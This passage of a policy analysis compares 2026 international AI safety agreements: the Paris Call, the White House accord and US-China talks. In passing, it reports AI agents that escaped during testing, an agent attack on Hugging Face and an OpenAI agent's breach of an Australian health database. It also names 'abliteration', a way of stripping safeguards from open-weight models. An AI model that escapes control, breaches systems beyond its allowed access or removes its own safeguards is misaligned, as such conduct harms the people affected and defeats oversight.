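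| Subject | Who makes the commitment | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and risk management | Everyone | Establish a common framework | The deadline and any limits on risk |
| Test results | Everyone | Publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format | Who decides what is sensitive |
| Safety standards | Everyone | Ensure strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise | What happens where a country has none |
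| Disclosure | Developers | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | When, and in how much detail |
| Outside testing | Developers | Support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Which models, and how much access |
| Shutdown | Developers | Build mechanisms that can stop models under their control | When to use them |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | Offer confidential channels, without retaliation | The deadline |
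| Liability | Governments | Recognise that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage | Whether to pass such a law |
| Serious incidents | Everyone | Share information and develop early warnings | What to report, to whom and how fast |

The promise of shutdown mechanisms is probably the strongest, because it covers training and internal use as well as released models. The agents that escaped in 2026 were being tested at the time, and the Council of Europe's treaty largely excludes that kind of research. Developers also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a way of removing the safeguards from a model with published weights, but don't say what they will do about it.

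The signatories' general commitment on incidents is weaker in the details. They "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about them, and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Their promise on safety standards depends on what each country has enacted, and only three of the nine states belong to the EU, whose binding rules were the most complete in the survey by Schwab and colleagues.

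The Paris Call has no deadlines, no secretariat and no date for another meeting. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy mention verification once, in a list of matters that need immediate results. The Canadian copy omits the word, possibly because it reproduces an earlier draft. Under the commitments, national authorities and independent evaluators would check compliance with safety standards, but no common body would check whether the signatories did what they had promised.

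The attack on Hugging Face shows how much difference the Call might make, since both Hugging Face and OpenAI, which developed the agents, have signed it. In a similar attack, OpenAI would be breaking its word if it had no way to shut the agents down. It has also accepted in principle that it should share information about such an incident. But it would face no deadline for warning Hugging Face and no penalty for keeping quiet, and it would have no designated authority to notify.

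*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Call sets no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks teeth. On risk limits, the Call is weaker than the commitments that companies made in Seoul two years earlier. Those companies promised to define intolerable risk and publish their definitions by the next summit, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Each company chose its own limit, as states do under the Paris Agreement, but outsiders at least had a date on which to check whether it had done so.

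The Call does, however, take the danger much more seriously than the 2025 Paris summit did. Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) quotes a campaigner's complaint that the summit's draft declaration said "absolutely nothing" about the security risks of superintelligent systems. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that Britain refused to sign the final version partly because it did not adequately address national security. Britain signed the 2026 text, which names loss of control, cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

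### Companies that sign beside states

Normally, only states and international organisations become parties to treaties. The Paris Call is a political declaration, so Anthropic and Microsoft could sign it, and no government can take another to court over it.

The arrangement has a practical advantage because companies build nearly all frontier models and employ the engineers who can switch them off. Macron obtained promises from three of the most important American firms even though their government had not signed, which no climate-style treaty between states could have done. Companies had joined such texts before (the Élysée's 2025 *AI Action Summit Declaration* lists Hugging Face as a signatory), but the new Call gives developers duties of their own.

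Those duties are light, however. Developers promise to support outside evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", which is close to promising to continue what they already do. A later chief executive could easily drop the commitments. Google and Meta did not sign, so if the duties ever became burdensome, the signatories would be at a disadvantage to two of their largest competitors. The free-rider problem would then arise between companies as well as between states.

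The civil society signatories may matter more than they seem to. SaferAI, one of the four, already grades developers on how they manage risk. Climate Action Tracker does similar work on governments' climate targets without any official role. If companies published their test results in a standard format, groups like these could compare them and draw attention to gaps, although companies would still decide which results were too sensitive to publish.

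### What the United States did instead

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, but his government did not sign. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, questions how effective the commitments can be without the two countries leading the AI race. Those two countries have most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, and the 24 states that signed one text or the other have little of it.

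The United States has preferred arrangements that it leads. At the G7 summit in Evian in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition. The discussion there was among allies, so China had no part in it.

On 29 September Trump signed a one-page accord at the White House with Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). He also compared it to a constitution (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*), but Euronews' description of it as an accord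 to "self-police" is more accurate (*AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta have signed only the accord, and Microsoft has signed only the Call. The accord's members are all American, and it gives China no reason to slow down.

In mid-November the United States and partners including Australia signed a declaration to protect AI supply chains under the Pax Silica initiative. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* reports eight partners, but Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* reports nine. The declaration aims to guard against risks connected with China. It sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

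A group like this could one day control much of what an AI treaty might withhold from countries that do not join. It does not now work as a non-party measure, because accepting safety rules would not free China from any restrictions.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After their September summit in Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree* that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

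The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the American name does not mean the talks are only about AI that far exceeds humans. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House had announced both leaders agreed to use the term.

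Within a week, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He had also said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. His officials still continued the talks. Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), published on 11 November.

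The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI, but this is a news aggregator's account and doesn't explain what the guardrails would be. It adds that the United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports just before the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said a day later that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than Xi's understanding with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

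The incident channel and the rule about human involvement closely resemble the two restraints Muhammad Amir proposed that Australia draft. The superpowers arrived at both without an Australian text. This supports Amir's view that great powers will accept rules that also protect them, but weakens the case that they need a middle power to draft the rules.

The channel is still mostly a promise. Public statements do not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. A government also has reasons not to report an incident, since doing so would show a rival how capable its models are and how badly it controls them. The channel will probably work best for incidents that the other side would notice anyway, such as an escaped agent on its servers, where a quick explanation could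 keep officials from mistaking an accident for an attack.

The channel would not give either government a way to check whether the other was holding back, which is what states most need to know in an assurance game. The Cold War offers a hopeful precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August, but they had already been negotiating over tests for years and could detect most forbidden ones from a distance.

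### Pledge and review, or a substitute for it

The table compares the two texts with the Paris Agreement.

| | Paris Agreement | September statement | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Nearly every state, but no longer the United States | 20 countries and the European Commission | Nine states, about ten companies and some civil society groups |
| Duties | Submit a pledge every five years and pursue measures to achieve it | None, only requests | Build shutdown mechanisms, disclose risks and develop a common framework |
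| Reporting | Regular reports on emissions and progress | A request to share incident reports | Standardised test results, with no schedule |
| Review | Experts review each state's reports, and a stocktake covers the world every five years | None | No joint review; national authorities and independent evaluators check compliance with safety standards |
| Consequences | None for missing a target; a committee can publish a finding on missing pledges or reports | None | None |
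| Exit | One year's notice, after three years | No duties to leave | No procedure |

The Paris Agreement's weak duties helped it attract members that produce well over four-fifths of the world's emissions, even without the United States. The two AI texts ask for even less, yet the countries that matter most have not signed them. Low demands were evidently not enough to attract the United States, which had signed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations. China often prefers to set the agenda itself, and in 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai.

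The Paris Agreement grew out of the Copenhagen accord of 2009, which was weak but set a deadline of 31 January 2010 for states to submit their targets. The Paris Call contains no comparable request, so it is currently closer to the Bletchley Declaration than to the Copenhagen accord. It would become a simple pledge-and-review system if each signatory had to file a list of what it would do by a certain date and report on it a year later in a common format. The items could be yes-or-no duties, like the independent tests in Halvia's imaginary pledge.

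Such texts could do harm by taking the place of real rules, since a government that wants to look active can sign a declaration and then do nothing. The White House accord comes closest to this, because Trump presented it as an achievement while rejecting stronger measures with China. In Australia, by contrast, Albanese signed in September and his government still promised binding rules in November, though an OpenAI agent's breach of the national health system's database probably influenced that promise more than the statement did.

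The companies have not treated their signatures as sufficient either. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day at the start of December. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) summarises the proposals of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He would require risk assessments and independent audits, with evaluators working inside the companies. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei also suggested that governments should be able to block training or releases, a power the Paris Call does not include.

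David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies would shape regulation for their own benefit. The objection is somewhat convincing when applied to audits, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. It is less convincing when applied to the waiting period, which would hold back the leading developers the most because they have the best models to build with.

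The waiting period is also a reason Washington might want China to accept the same rule. Finke estimated the American lead at about seven months. If each wait delayed American developers by two to three months while their Chinese rivals carried on, about three new models would use up the lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because developers could keep working with their older models during each wait.

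Britain's government wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. The G20 would bring the United States and China into the discussion, but it works by consensus, so either country could block any rule.
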